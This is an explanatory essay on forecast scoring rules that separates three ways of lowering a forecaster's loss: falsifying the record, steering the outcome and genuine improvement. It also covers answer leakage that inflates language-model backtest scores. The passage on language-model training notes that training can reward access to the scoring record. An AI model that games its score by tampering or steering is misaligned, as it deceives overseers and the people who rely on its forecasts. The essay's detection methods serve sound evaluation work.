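# Three ways to raise a prediction score: tampering, outcome steering and genuine improvement

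## How a prediction is scored and where the score can be changed

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow. A single forecast is hard to call right or wrong, since a 30 percent chance of rain is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one. Scoring rules are formulas that turn a stated probability and an outcome into a number, and the average of these numbers over many forecasts measures how accurate the forecaster is. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to meteorology, from which it spread to economics, psychology and machine learning, often with money or another reward attached to the score.

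When a reward depends on the average score, it matters how a forecaster improves that score. The forecaster, which may be a person, a trader or an AI system, can predict better, change what happens so that the prediction comes out right, or falsify the record of what happened. Each of these improves the average, and the average alone does not show which one took place. Following one forecast from when it is stated to when the reward arrives shows why.

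### One forecast, from statement to payment

Suppose a town has a bridge over a river, and the flood level at the bridge is 4 metres. Every morning the town's forecaster states a probability that the river will pass 4 metres before midnight. Today she states 0.3.

The town wants to know whether the water will rise above 4 metres that day. That rise is the *target event*. Nobody at the town hall watches the water directly. A gauge on the bridge measures its height every fifteen minutes and sends the readings to a log. At midnight a clerk looks up the day's highest reading and stores a 1 if it is above 4 metres and a 0 if it is not. That digit is the *record*, and the gauge log is the *resolution source*. A formula then combines the record with the morning's forecast of 0.3 into a score, and at the end of the month the town pays the forecaster according to her average score. If the forecaster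 were an AI model in training, the score would serve as a training signal instead of determining pay, and the training procedure would adjust the model's parameters to make better-scoring forecasts more likely.

The formula uses the recorded outcome, which can differ from what the river did. If a branch jams the gauge on a day when the streets flood, the record holds a 0, and a forecaster who stated 0.9 receives a large penalty even though nobody has cheated. Renooij, in *Forecast Verification and the Uncertain Truth*, observes that existing scores, including Brier's, assume that someone can observe the outcome with certainty, although in practice the truth is often in doubt, and proposes a score that allows for this doubt. The doubt is small with a working gauge. But somebody has to judge a question like "did the ceasefire hold?", and the record can then differ considerably from what happened.

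### Brier loss and the logarithmic score

The best-known formula comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was worried about forecasters who resort to "hedging" or "playing the system". It is often easier, he wrote, to work out how different forecasts would affect the verification score than to work out the weather, so a forecaster may put down something other than what he thinks will occur. For a yes-or-no question his remedy comes down to the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the record $y$:

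$$L_{\text{Brier}} = (p - y)^2$$

The forecaster's 0.3 costs her $(0.3-1)^2 = 0.49$ if the record shows a flood and $0.3^2 = 0.09$ if it does not. A perfect forecast costs 0, and complete certainty of the wrong outcome costs 1. Since this is a penalty, lower is better, and a forecaster "raises the score" by lowering the loss. (The literature contains both conventions, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, and some authors flip the sign so that higher is better. Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", which gives exactly double the values used here.)

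Brier illustrated the score with ten actual forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts had an average loss of 0.095 in the halved form. Forecasting the period's rain frequency of 0.3 every time would have given a loss of 0.21, and forecasting a long-run frequency of 0.2 every time would have given 0.22. Recognising that the period was wetter than usual therefore reduces the loss by only 0.01, while the forecasters' ability to tell which occasions would be wet reduced it by a further 0.115.

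The *logarithmic score* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, which is $-\ln p$ if the flood came and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it did not. The forecast of 0.3 now receives a penalty of 1.20 if the flood came and 0.36 if it did not. The two formulas differ most when a near-certain forecast turns out to be wrong. A forecaster who states 0.01 before a flood receives a penalty of 0.98 under Brier's formula and 4.6 under the logarithmic one. If she states 0, the penalties are 1 and infinity. As Waghmare and Ziegel stress, two reasonable scores can therefore rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, and no amount of further data will settle the disagreement.

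### Why the honest report is the best one

Suppose the forecaster believes that the chance of a flood is $q$, and states $p$. Her expected Brier loss is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term on the right does not contain $p$, so her stated probability cannot change it. The first term is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so she does best by stating what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring formula a *proper scoring rule* if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. The logarithmic score is strictly proper as well.

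Not every sensible-looking formula has the property. Take the plain absolute difference between $p$ and $y$, without the square. For a forecaster who believes that the chance is 0.3, the expected losses are:

| Stated probability | Brier loss | Logarithmic score | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 (her belief) | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
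| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

If forecasts are scored by the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, a forecaster expects to score best by saying a flood is impossible, even though she thinks the chance is nearly one in three. Brier wanted to rule out this kind of misreporting.

Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of the property to a 1956 paper by the computer scientist John McCarthy. McCarthy (1981) described the set-up in a letter to Martin Shubik. A client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he assigns and the weather that follows, and needs a payment rule under which the weatherman "will tell you his actual subjective probabilities". The weatherman can also run experiments at his own expense, and the client wants him to run the ones the client would choose if the client had to pay for them and face the decision himself. McCarthy's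 solution was, in effect, to sell the weatherman the business and add a fair side bet on the weather, at the odds that held before any experiment. (McCarthy conceded that a colleague, Gleason, had found an error affecting the case of just two kinds of weather, and that he himself had lost interest before he understood it. The calculation above does not depend on that result.) A payment rule can thus give a forecaster reason both to report honestly and to find out more.

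### The assumption that nobody can touch the event

The calculation varies $p$ and holds $q$ fixed, which is an assumption about the world. McCarthy stated it in a 1956 paper, quoted in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025): "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". The principal is whoever pays for the forecast. Most work on scoring rules makes a similar assumption, usually without stating it.

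It was reasonable to assume that weather forecasters had no influence on the events they predicted, since they cannot make it rain. Forecasters of prices, elections or product launches may well be able to influence the event, and so may the people who read the forecast. Sometimes the prediction itself affects the outcome, as when a flood warning leads engineers to lower the reservoir upstream. Such a prediction is *performative*, and the forecaster may no longer get the best expected score by stating their actual belief.

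Honesty stays optimal when a forecaster influences the event through an action separate from her forecast. If she raises the chance of a flood to 0.9 and honestly states 0.9, her expected loss is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, down from 0.21. No statement can reduce the term $q(1-q)$, but it shrinks when someone brings the event closer to certain to happen or certain not to happen. A proper scoring rule therefore gives no protection against this kind of influence. It gives the forecaster a reason to report her belief truthfully, but doesn't stop her from making the flood more likely.

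The quoted assumption covers the event but not the record of it, and the algebra works for the event only if $y$ is recorded correctly. The town cares about water in the streets, while the $y$ in the formula is a digit in a file. If someone can edit the file, the proof still holds for the digit, so the best report is an honest forecast of what the file will contain.

### Three places where the score can change

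A river forecaster can raise her score at three points. *Tampering* means raising the score by falsifying the record or the score, without changing the target event. For example, she could alter the gauge log to match her forecast. *Outcome steering* means raising the score by changing the target event, through an action or through the prediction itself. She could open a sluice upstream so that the river really does pass 4 metres. *Genuine improvement* means raising the score by knowing more about a target event that she does not influence, for example by building a better rainfall model.

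Suppose a river floods on 30 percent of days in the wet season, and a forecaster has stated 0.3 every morning, for an average loss of 0.21. Her new rainfall model identifies a quarter of the days, on which the chance of a flood is 0.9. On the rest, the chance is 0.1. Floods are as frequent as before ($0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.3$), but she now states 0.9 or 0.1, and her expected loss falls to 0.09.

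The forecaster could get the same average without the model if she controlled the sluice. She would pick a quarter of the days, release enough water on them to make the chance of a flood 0.9, and hold water back on the others to bring it down to 0.1. She could also leave the river alone and, if she had the password to the log, edit it until it showed floods at the same frequencies. In all three cases, the town hall has forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1, records that support them, and an average that has dropped from 0.21 to 0.09. The model gives the town useful warnings, but the sluice gives it floods on days the forecaster chose, and the edited log gives it a partly invented history of the river.

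With full control of the sluice or the log, she could also go below 0.09 and reach a loss of 0, which no rainfall model is likely to achieve. A suspiciously good score may therefore be a sign of steering or tampering, but a forecaster who does either in moderation can get a score that looks like genuine improvement. To tell the cases apart, the town needs other information, such as readings from a second gauge or her results on a river she has no access to.

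### Contests, markets and language models

Forecasting contests are the simplest example of the whole chain from prediction to score. On the public sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, people state probabilities for questions about world events. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Good Judgment Open scores these with the Brier score and Metaculus with the logarithmic score. Professional weather forecasts have long been scored in the same way. *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988) reports that the US National Weather Service used a slightly modified Brier score for its probabilities of rain.

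In a *prediction market*, the forecaster trades contracts and need not state a probability. The usual contract pays 1 dollar if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, give the standard interpretation that a contract trading at 30 cents implies a 30 percent chance of the event. They mention that the literature contains caveats about this interpretation but does not treat them as critical for typical uses. A trader who believes the chance is 40 percent can buy at 30 cents and expect to gain 10 cents per contract, and her buying tends to move the price towards 40 cents. In many markets, such as recreational ones on politics, participants trade with each other, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

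A sponsor who wants the information can instead pay for it through an automated market maker, an algorithm that trades with anyone and can lose only a limited amount. Here the link to scoring rules is exact. As Wang and Pfeiffer explain, a trader who moves the price from one probability to another receives the difference between their scores. With Brier loss, moving the flood price from 0.3 to 0.6 earns her 0.33 if the flood comes (the loss falls from 0.49 to 0.16) and costs her 0.27 if it does not. If she believes the probability is 0.6, she expects to gain 0.09. Her payment depends on the gauge log that settles the contract, so the log matters to her as much as it did to the town's forecaster.

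Developers train language models with a scoring rule well before anyone asks the models about the future. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that the cross-entropy loss used in this training is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. During training on existing text, the model predicts the next piece of a passage, and the record used to score it is what somebody has already written. A researcher can also give a finished model the same questions that human contestants answer and score its probabilities in the same way. If a developer then trains the model on such questions, the loss on each settled question becomes the training signal. Training reinforces whatever lowered the loss, whether that was a better understanding of rainfall or access to the gauge log.

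## Two checks that tell the three routes apart

Suppose that three river forecasters, each in a town of her own, have one tool each: the rainfall model, the sluice or the password to the gauge log. Each river floods on 30 percent of days. All three forecasters state 0.9 on a quarter of the days and 0.1 on the rest, and after 400 days the towns have identical files:

| Stated probability | Days | Floods in the record | Loss if flood | Loss if dry |
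|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 30 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The more likely outcome appears in the record on 360 days, with a squared error of 0.01 each, and the less likely one on 40 days, with a squared error of 0.81 each. The average is $(360 \times 0.01 + 40 \times 0.81)/400 = 0.09$, compared with 0.21 for a constant forecast of 0.3.

The informed forecaster relies on her model. The steerer has no model. She picks 100 days at random and states a 0.9 chance of flood for each. Thirty of those days would have flooded anyway, and she uses the sluice to cause floods on 60 more. Of the other 300 days, 90 would have flooded, and she prevents 60 of those floods by holding water back. The tamperer knows as little about rain as the steerer, and she leaves the river alone. She changes 60 dry days to floods in the log and 60 floods to dry days.

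### Why the accuracy figures match

*A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) bases the assessment of forecasts on the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, which is how often each stated probability occurs together with each outcome. The table above gives the whole distribution. Brier loss, the logarithmic score and every other accuracy statistic are functions of it, so they are the same for all three forecasters. Harold Brooks, a meteorologist at the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, warns that this approach can require very large datasets, particularly for comparing two forecasting methods. Even unlimited data would not distinguish these three forecasters, because their tables would still be identical.

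Calibration doesn't distinguish the three forecasters either. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events she gives a 90 percent chance happen 90 percent of the time, and all three are calibrated according to the recorded outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions influence the outcomes they are about. It calls such a model stable when its predictions are calibrated against the outcomes that result from acting on them. A model can therefore be well calibrated and still strongly influence what it predicts.

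The algebra shows where the information gets lost. When the average forecast equals the frequency of the event, as it does here, the expected Brier loss is

$$\text{Var}(p) + \text{Var}(y) - 2\,\text{Cov}(p, y)$$

The variance of the forecasts is 0.12, the variance of the outcomes is 0.21, and the covariance, which measures how far the two move together, is 0.12. The loss is therefore $0.12 + 0.21 - 0.24 = 0.09$. If the forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes, the covariance would be 0 and the loss 0.33. Each forecaster has raised the covariance from 0 to 0.12. But covariance is symmetric, so it has the same value whether someone fitted the forecasts to the floods, the floods to the forecasts, or the log entries to the forecasts.

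### Measuring again, and cutting off influence

*Re-measurement* means checking the target event by a source that is independent of the record. In the river towns, that could be the high-water marks on the bridge pier or a second gauge that the forecaster doesn't know about. (Neighbouring weather stations can do the same job for a suspect temperature sensor, such as the one in Paris that a later section describes.)

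In the tamperer's town, the pier shows that the river flooded on 30 of the 100 days with a forecast of 0.9 and on 90 of the 300 days with a forecast of 0.1. Her average loss against the real floods is

$$\frac{(30 \times 0.01 + 70 \times 0.81) + (90 \times 0.81 + 210 \times 0.01)}{400} = \frac{57 + 75}{400} = 0.33$$

The informed forecaster and the steerer both stay at 0.09. The steerer's floods really happened, so any accurate instrument would record them.

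The *no-influence comparison* detects the steerer by scoring the forecaster on events that neither her prediction nor her actions could affect. Suppose that on randomly chosen days, after the forecaster has handed in a sealed prediction, an engineer locks the sluice and someone reads the marks on the pier. On those days the river floods 30 percent of the time whatever the steerer predicted, so her loss is calculated the same way as the tamperer's and comes to 0.33. The tamperer's loss is again 0.33. The informed forecaster's loss is 0.09, because her model works as well with the sluice locked as with it open.

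| Forecaster | Recorded loss | Re-measured loss | No-influence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Steerer | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Tamperer | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The engineer has to lock the sluice after the forecast and without warning. If a steerer knew beforehand that she had no access, she would state 0.3 that day and score 0.21, and the comparison would understate her influence. Someone has to re-measure the no-influence days as well. If the town scored them from the gauge log, the tamperer would edit those entries too and pass with 0.09.

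Re-measurement shows that a record is false, but not whether someone tampered with it, since a branch in the gauge also produces wrong entries. The direction of the errors helps distinguish tampering from a fault. Suppose the gauge in the informed forecaster's town records the wrong result on a random 5 percent of days. Most of her forecasts point the right way, so most of the errors count against her, and her recorded loss rises to about 0.12 while her re-measured loss stays at 0.09. Because random faults make a good forecaster look worse, tampering is the more likely explanation when nearly every false entry favours the forecast.

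### Splitting a gain into three parts

The three losses, together with the baseline of 0.21, allow the town to divide a forecaster's gain. Write $L_{\text{base}}$ for the baseline loss, $L_{\text{rec}}$ for the recorded loss, $L_{\text{re}}$ for the re-measured loss and $L_{\text{no}}$ for the no-influence loss. Then

$$L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{rec}} = \underbrace{(L_{\text{re}} - L_{\text{rec}})}_{\text{tampering}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{no}} - L_{\text{re}})}_{\text{steering}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{no}})}_{\text{genuine}}$$

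This is bookkeeping for the river example and not an established theorem. The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation holds for any four numbers. Each of the three forecasters has a total gain of $0.21 - 0.09 = 0.12$, and it divides as follows:

| Forecaster | Tampering part | Steering part | Genuine part | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Steerer | 0 | 0.24 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
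| Tamperer | 0.24 | 0 | −0.12 | 0.12 |

The negative entries show the loss from bluffing. Someone who knows nothing about tomorrow's rain and states 0.9 or 0.1 scores 0.12 worse on average than someone who states 0.3 every day. The steerer and the tamperer have to make up that 0.12 before they gain anything, which is why their influence adds 0.24 to the score.

The closest published relative is a split into two parts. *Performative Power* (2022) introduced it for firms whose predictions affect their users, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, present it as follows. Let $\phi$ be the model now in use, $\theta$ a new one, and $\mathcal{D}(\cdot)$ the distribution of data that results from using a model. The loss of the new model once it is in use, which they call its performative risk $\text{PR}(\theta)$, is

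$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big(\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))\big)$$

The term before the bracket is the new model's loss under present conditions, and a developer lowers it by *learning*. The bracket is the change in loss caused by the model's own effect on the data, and a developer lowers it by *steering*. A video platform, for example, can learn what people like to watch, or it can steer them towards videos that are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the formula a tautology.

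In the river example, $\text{PR}(\theta)$ is the re-measured loss and the term before the bracket is roughly the no-influence loss. The second match is only approximate because "present conditions" may already reflect the influence of the model now in use. The formula has no term for tampering. It uses the outcome data as recorded, so a false record would count as learning or steering, depending on when the falsification began.

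One limit of the three-part split is that the result can depend on the order of subtraction. Suppose a forecaster uses the sluice when she can and edits the log when that fails, with a recorded loss of 0.09, a re-measured loss of 0.21 and a no-influence loss of 0.33. The equation above attributes 0.12 to tampering and 0.12 to steering. If the town had locked the sluice first but still let her edit the log, she would have edited more entries, her recorded loss would have stayed at 0.09, and the town would have attributed all 0.24 to tampering. When a forecaster can substitute one route for the other, there is no uniquely correct division between them.

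The genuine part also measures how good the forecaster's statements are, which can differ from how much she knows. Suppose a tamperer with a mediocre rainfall model states 0.9 on days when the river floods 60 percent of the time, and 0.1 on days when it floods 20 percent of the time. If she had honestly stated 0.6 and 0.2, her loss would have been 0.18, so her model is worth 0.03. But she exaggerates because she can edit the log afterwards, and her re-measured loss is 0.21. The split then gives her a genuine part of exactly zero, even though she does know something.

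The no-influence questions must also be comparable with the ordinary ones. Testing the steerer on another town's river would be easier than locking a sluice, but if that river floods on only 10 percent of days, anyone who predicts 0.1 every morning gets a loss of 0.09 without any skill. The informed forecaster could also fail such a test without having cheated, if her model covers only her own valley. Choosing the no-influence days at random on the same river avoids both problems. Even then, the part counted as genuine can include leakage (access to the answer in a test that is meant to exclude it), and a forecaster with leaked answers passes both checks.

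### How many questions the checks need

A town can't re-measure everything, so it has to sample. If a share $f$ of the records is false, the chance that $n$ random checks miss every false one is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

For $f = 0.05$ the result is 58.4, so 59 checks give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one falsehood. The tamperer above falsified 120 of 400 records, or 30 percent, so nine checks would give the same chance of catching her. If someone falsified 1 percent of a long series, it would take 299 checks. *Potential strategies for strengthening surveillance of lymphatic filariasis in American Samoa* uses the same formula to calculate how many people health workers must test to find at least one case of infection.

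A small batch needs slightly fewer checks, since each check leaves fewer records to search. *Statistical Sampling*, a manual from the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, calls the method *discovery sampling* and describes it as a guard against fraud. Its tables give 55 checks for a batch of 500 records if 25 are false, and 225 if only five are.

If the town finds no false records in 59 checks, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 percent of its records are false. Each false entry in the forecaster's favour replaces a loss of 0.81 with one of 0.01, so falsifying 5 percent of the records could still lower the average loss by $0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.04$, a third of what the informed forecaster gained with her model.

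To estimate the size of the tampering part, the town can average the gap between re-measured and recorded loss over its sample, which is the equivalent of what GAO calls *difference estimation*. In GAO's worked example, auditors re-examine 50 out of 10,000 small purchases and estimate that the agency overpaid by about $71 per purchase, give or take $14. For the tamperer, 59 checks would turn up about 18 false records and put the tampering part at 0.24, give or take 0.09. If only 5 percent of records were false, 59 checks would turn up about three. GAO wants at least ten discrepancies before an auditor relies on such an estimate, so three would be enough to prove that something is wrong but too few to estimate reliably how much.

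A larger sample can't make up for a bad second source. GAO gives the example of a scale that is one pound off, which gives the wrong average weight however many people step on it. If the town's second gauge takes its readings from the old gauge's log, every false reading in the log will match, whether the town makes 59 checks or 5,900.

An obvious test for steering is whether floods become more common when the forecaster has access to the sluice. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* (Gan, 2025) gives the standard calculation for comparing two proportions. Suppose the town accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm (the significance level) and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (the power). Detecting a rise in flood days from 30 to 40 percent then takes about 356 days with access and another 356 without. Detecting a rise from 30 to 50 percent,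 Gan's own example, takes 93 days in each group.

The steerer would pass this test however long it ran. She caused 60 floods and prevented 60, so her river floods on 30 percent of days whether the sluice is open or locked. Comparing frequencies only catches people who push mostly in one direction. The town has to compare losses instead, which also takes much less time. By Gan's formula for comparing two averages, about 30 days in each group are enough to tell a loss of 0.09 from one of 0.33 at the same significance and power. The formula is rough for groups this small, so a careful town would add some days. Smaller differences in loss take longer to detect. If the forecaster's loss rose only from 0.09 to 0.21 with the sluice locked, the test would need nearly 100 days per group.

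### What sealing a forecast prevents

Keeping the forecast secret until the day is over ensures that no engineer lowers the reservoir because of it, and it is much easier than locking a sluice. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the idea to the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who in 1954 distinguished private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, which can change events.

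Sealing a forecast only blocks influence through the announcement. The forecaster still knows that she wrote 0.9 this morning, and she can still walk to the sluice or log in to the gauge. The steerer would score 0.09 with sealed forecasts, just as she does with published ones.

Sealing is still useful for finding out how a forecaster steers. Suppose another forecaster never touches the sluice, but the engineers trust her so much that they release water when she predicts a flood and hold it back when she doesn't. Sealing her forecasts would raise her loss from 0.09 to 0.33, and locking the sluice as well would not change it further. The town can therefore compare losses under published forecasts, sealed forecasts, and sealed forecasts with a locked sluice to divide the steering part into the effect of the announcement and the effect of the forecaster's actions.

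### The shopping list, and whose event it is

An example in the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) illustrates the difference between predicting and steering. A man shops with a list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. Suppose "butter" is on both lists but there is margarine in the basket. The shopper corrects the mismatch by changing what is in the basket, and the detective corrects it by changing his list. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

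A forecaster is supposed to work like the detective, except that she has to write her list before the man reaches the shop. A forecaster who steers the outcome writes "butter" and then slips butter into the basket. Tampering requires something Anscombe's story doesn't have, a separate record of what is in the basket. Suppose the detective's client never sees the basket and pays him if his list matches the till receipt. The detective can then write "butter", leave the margarine in the basket and forge the receipt. Re-measurement is like looking in the basket. The no-influence comparison is like sending the man to a shop that the detective can't enter.

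Anscombe also gives a reason not to rely on the wording of a forecast. She counts estimates of the future, orders and expressions of intention all as predictions, and distinguishes an intention from an estimate by the justification the speaker gives. "The river will flood today" could be an estimate or an expression of intention. If asked why, an informed forecaster would point to the rain upstream, while an honest steerer would give her reason for opening the sluice. By Anscombe's test, the steerer's forecast is an expression of intention.

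The route depends on which target event the user of the forecast cares about, not on the wording of the question. Suppose the question in the town's contract is, "Will the gauge log show more than 4 metres before midnight?" A forecaster who edits the log could argue that she has steered the outcome and not tampered, because she changed what the question was about. But the town wants to know about water in the streets, so for the town she has tampered. For a technician who is testing the software that reads the log and wants to know what the log will contain, the same edit is steering.

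The rule can also reclassify steering as tampering, depending on what the user wants to know. Suppose a hydrologist wants to know whether today's rain is enough to flood the valley. If the forecaster opens the sluice, the gauge correctly records more than 4 metres of water, but the rain was no heavier than before. The town really floods, but the hydrologist gets a false record of what the rain can do. She would have to re-measure the rainfall, while the town would have to re-measure the water at the bridge, so a user has to settle on a target event before choosing the instrument for the check. The same question comes up with five-minute Bitcoin contracts, which pay out according to whether the price has risen. A trader who buys enough Bitcoin to push the price up just before the deadline has steered the outcome for anyone who wanted to know the price at that moment, but she has falsified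 the measurement for anyone who used the price to measure what the wider market thinks Bitcoin is worth.

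## Predicting better, and results that only look like it

The informed river forecaster lowered her loss from 0.21 to 0.09 because her rainfall model identified the dangerous days. In 1973 Allan Murphy, who later co-wrote the verification framework described above, split Brier loss into three terms that show what makes up such a gain.

### Murphy's three terms

Sort the days into groups by the probability that the forecaster stated. Group $k$ has the stated probability $p_k$ and contains $n_k$ of the $N$ days, and the river floods on a share $o_k$ of them. Over all days it floods on a share $\bar{o}$. Then

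$$L = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

*Reliability* is the average squared gap between the probability the forecaster stated and how often floods followed. The name is confusing because a high value is bad, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster has 0. *Resolution* measures how much the flood frequency differs between the groups, and higher resolution lowers the loss. *Uncertainty* depends only on how often the river floods.

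The informed forecaster states 0.9 on a quarter of the days and 0.1 on the rest, and both numbers match the frequencies. Her loss is

$$0 - \left[0.25 \times (0.9-0.3)^2 + 0.75 \times (0.1-0.3)^2\right] + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0 - 0.12 + 0.21 = 0.09$$

Someone who states 0.3 every morning is also calibrated, but has a resolution of 0 and a loss of 0.21. The informed forecaster's lower loss therefore comes entirely from resolution.

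Better calibration improves the reliability term, and more information improves resolution. The tamperer with the mediocre model exaggerated chances of 0.6 and 0.2 into 0.9 and 0.1, and Murphy's split of her loss against the real floods is $0.03 - 0.03 + 0.21$. The loss from exaggerating cancelled the gain from the information she had. Stating the original chances would remove the first 0.03 and lower her loss to 0.18 without any new knowledge of rain, but getting down to 0.09 would take a better model.

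Resolution can improve while calibration worsens. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and a question about each one's chance of becoming pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1 percent is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5 percent to everyone else. Her calibration is worse, because she gave the front-runners 10 percent each and 20 percent of them won. But her Brier loss is lower, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099, because she gains 0.0019 in resolution and loses only 0.0005 in reliability.

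When scored on the recorded outcomes, the steerer and the tamperer get the same three terms as the informed forecaster. High resolution is therefore evidence of knowledge only if the record is accurate and the forecaster did not influence the event. Even then, she may be using knowledge that she would not have had at the time.

### Leakage through search

A forecaster can lower her loss without falsifying the record, affecting the river or improving her understanding of rain, so the three routes don't cover every case. The main exception is leakage, which occurs mostly in *backtests*. To avoid waiting months for results, researchers ask an AI system about events that have already happened and try to restrict it to information from before a chosen date.

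Sometimes the choice of questions reveals the answer. In 2021, it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. In a backtest run in 2025, the answer had to be "no", because a "yes" could not have been settled until she turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10 percent in another, allow shortcuts of this kind.

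Search engines leak far more. For *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for 393 settled Metaculus questions, with the date filter set to the day each question opened. They fetched about 100 pages per question, and a language model graded how much each page revealed. For 71 percent of the questions, at least one page contained strong evidence from after the cutoff, and for 41 percent, at least one gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81 and 55 percent.

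The leaks had ordinary causes. For a question about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database from 2017 to which editors had kept adding launches until 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Omissions can leak information too. If a timeline of US-Iranian conflict runs to 2025 and lists no war, the reader can infer that there was no war by 2024.

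El Lahib and colleagues then had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, forecast 93 questions from 2025, after its training data ended, with different sets of pages:

| Pages given to the model | Mean Brier loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Pages without leaks | 0.242 |
| Pages with strong or complete leaks | 0.108 |
| Only pages that give the answer | 0.129 |

Answering 0.5 every time gives a loss of 0.25, so the pages without leaks barely helped this model, while those that leaked the answer cut its loss by more than half. The researchers selected all 93 questions to have at least one page with the answer, so the drop to 0.108 shows how much a leak helps where one exists and would overstate the error in an average backtest. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so a misreading could affect both.

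Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *FORECASTGYM*, avoided the selection problem by recording search results while the questions were still open. From 14 September 2026 they queried four commercial search services every two days about 150 questions on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. After settlement they repeated the same searches for 60 of the questions. Three of the services could filter out pages published after a date, and a language model judged how often the filtered results still all but stated the outcome:

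| Search results | Outcome revealed | Brier loss of Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded before the event (Tavily) | 10% | 0.224 |
| Filtered afterwards: Serper | 43% | 0.194 |
| Filtered afterwards: Tavily | 60% | 0.137 |
| Filtered afterwards: Exa | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10 percent in the first row consists mostly of facts that were already public and false alarms by the judge, so the other percentages are probably somewhat too high as well. Exa's filter removed every page it had dated after the cutoff but let through undated pages, which made up 61 percent of its results. A developer who relied on the filter would have reported a loss of 0.080 for a system that scores 0.224 on live evidence.

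### Leakage from training data

An AI model's training data can also contain the outcome it is asked to predict. Auditors usually check for this by comparing the model's scores on questions settled before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check doesn't work. They scored five leading models on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, too late for the outcomes to be in the training data, and compared the older half with the newer half. Four of the five models still failed the check, with gaps of up to 0.061 in Brier loss. Training data is legitimately more informative about the months close to the cutoff, which produces the same kind of gap as leakage.

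If a model's average loss on questions from before its cutoff is 0.15, its honest loss could have been anything from 0.15 to 1, and scoring more of these questions would not by itself narrow that range.

A partial leak can remove most of a forecast's loss. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way from the honest forecast to the outcome. The remaining error is $(1-w)$ times the honest error, so the leak removes a share $1-(1-w)^2$ of the squared-error loss. For example, if the honest forecast of a flood is 0.3, the flood happens and $w = 0.5$, the forecast rises to 0.65. The loss falls from 0.49 to 0.12, which is three quarters of the reduction from full memorisation. Most of the gain comes from surprising outcomes that the training data covered well, because a leak can only slightly improve a forecast that was already close to the outcome.

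An auditor needs information from outside the backtest to measure leakage. One method is to look for a jump in the loss exactly at the training cutoff. This assumes that legitimate knowledge fades gradually, while memorised outcomes stop abruptly. Another is to compare the suspect model with one that cannot have seen the outcomes. If the suspect model scores 0.05 better on older questions than on newer ones, and the clean model scores 0.03 better, the estimated leakage is 0.02. This works only if both models would have the same advantage on older questions without leakage.

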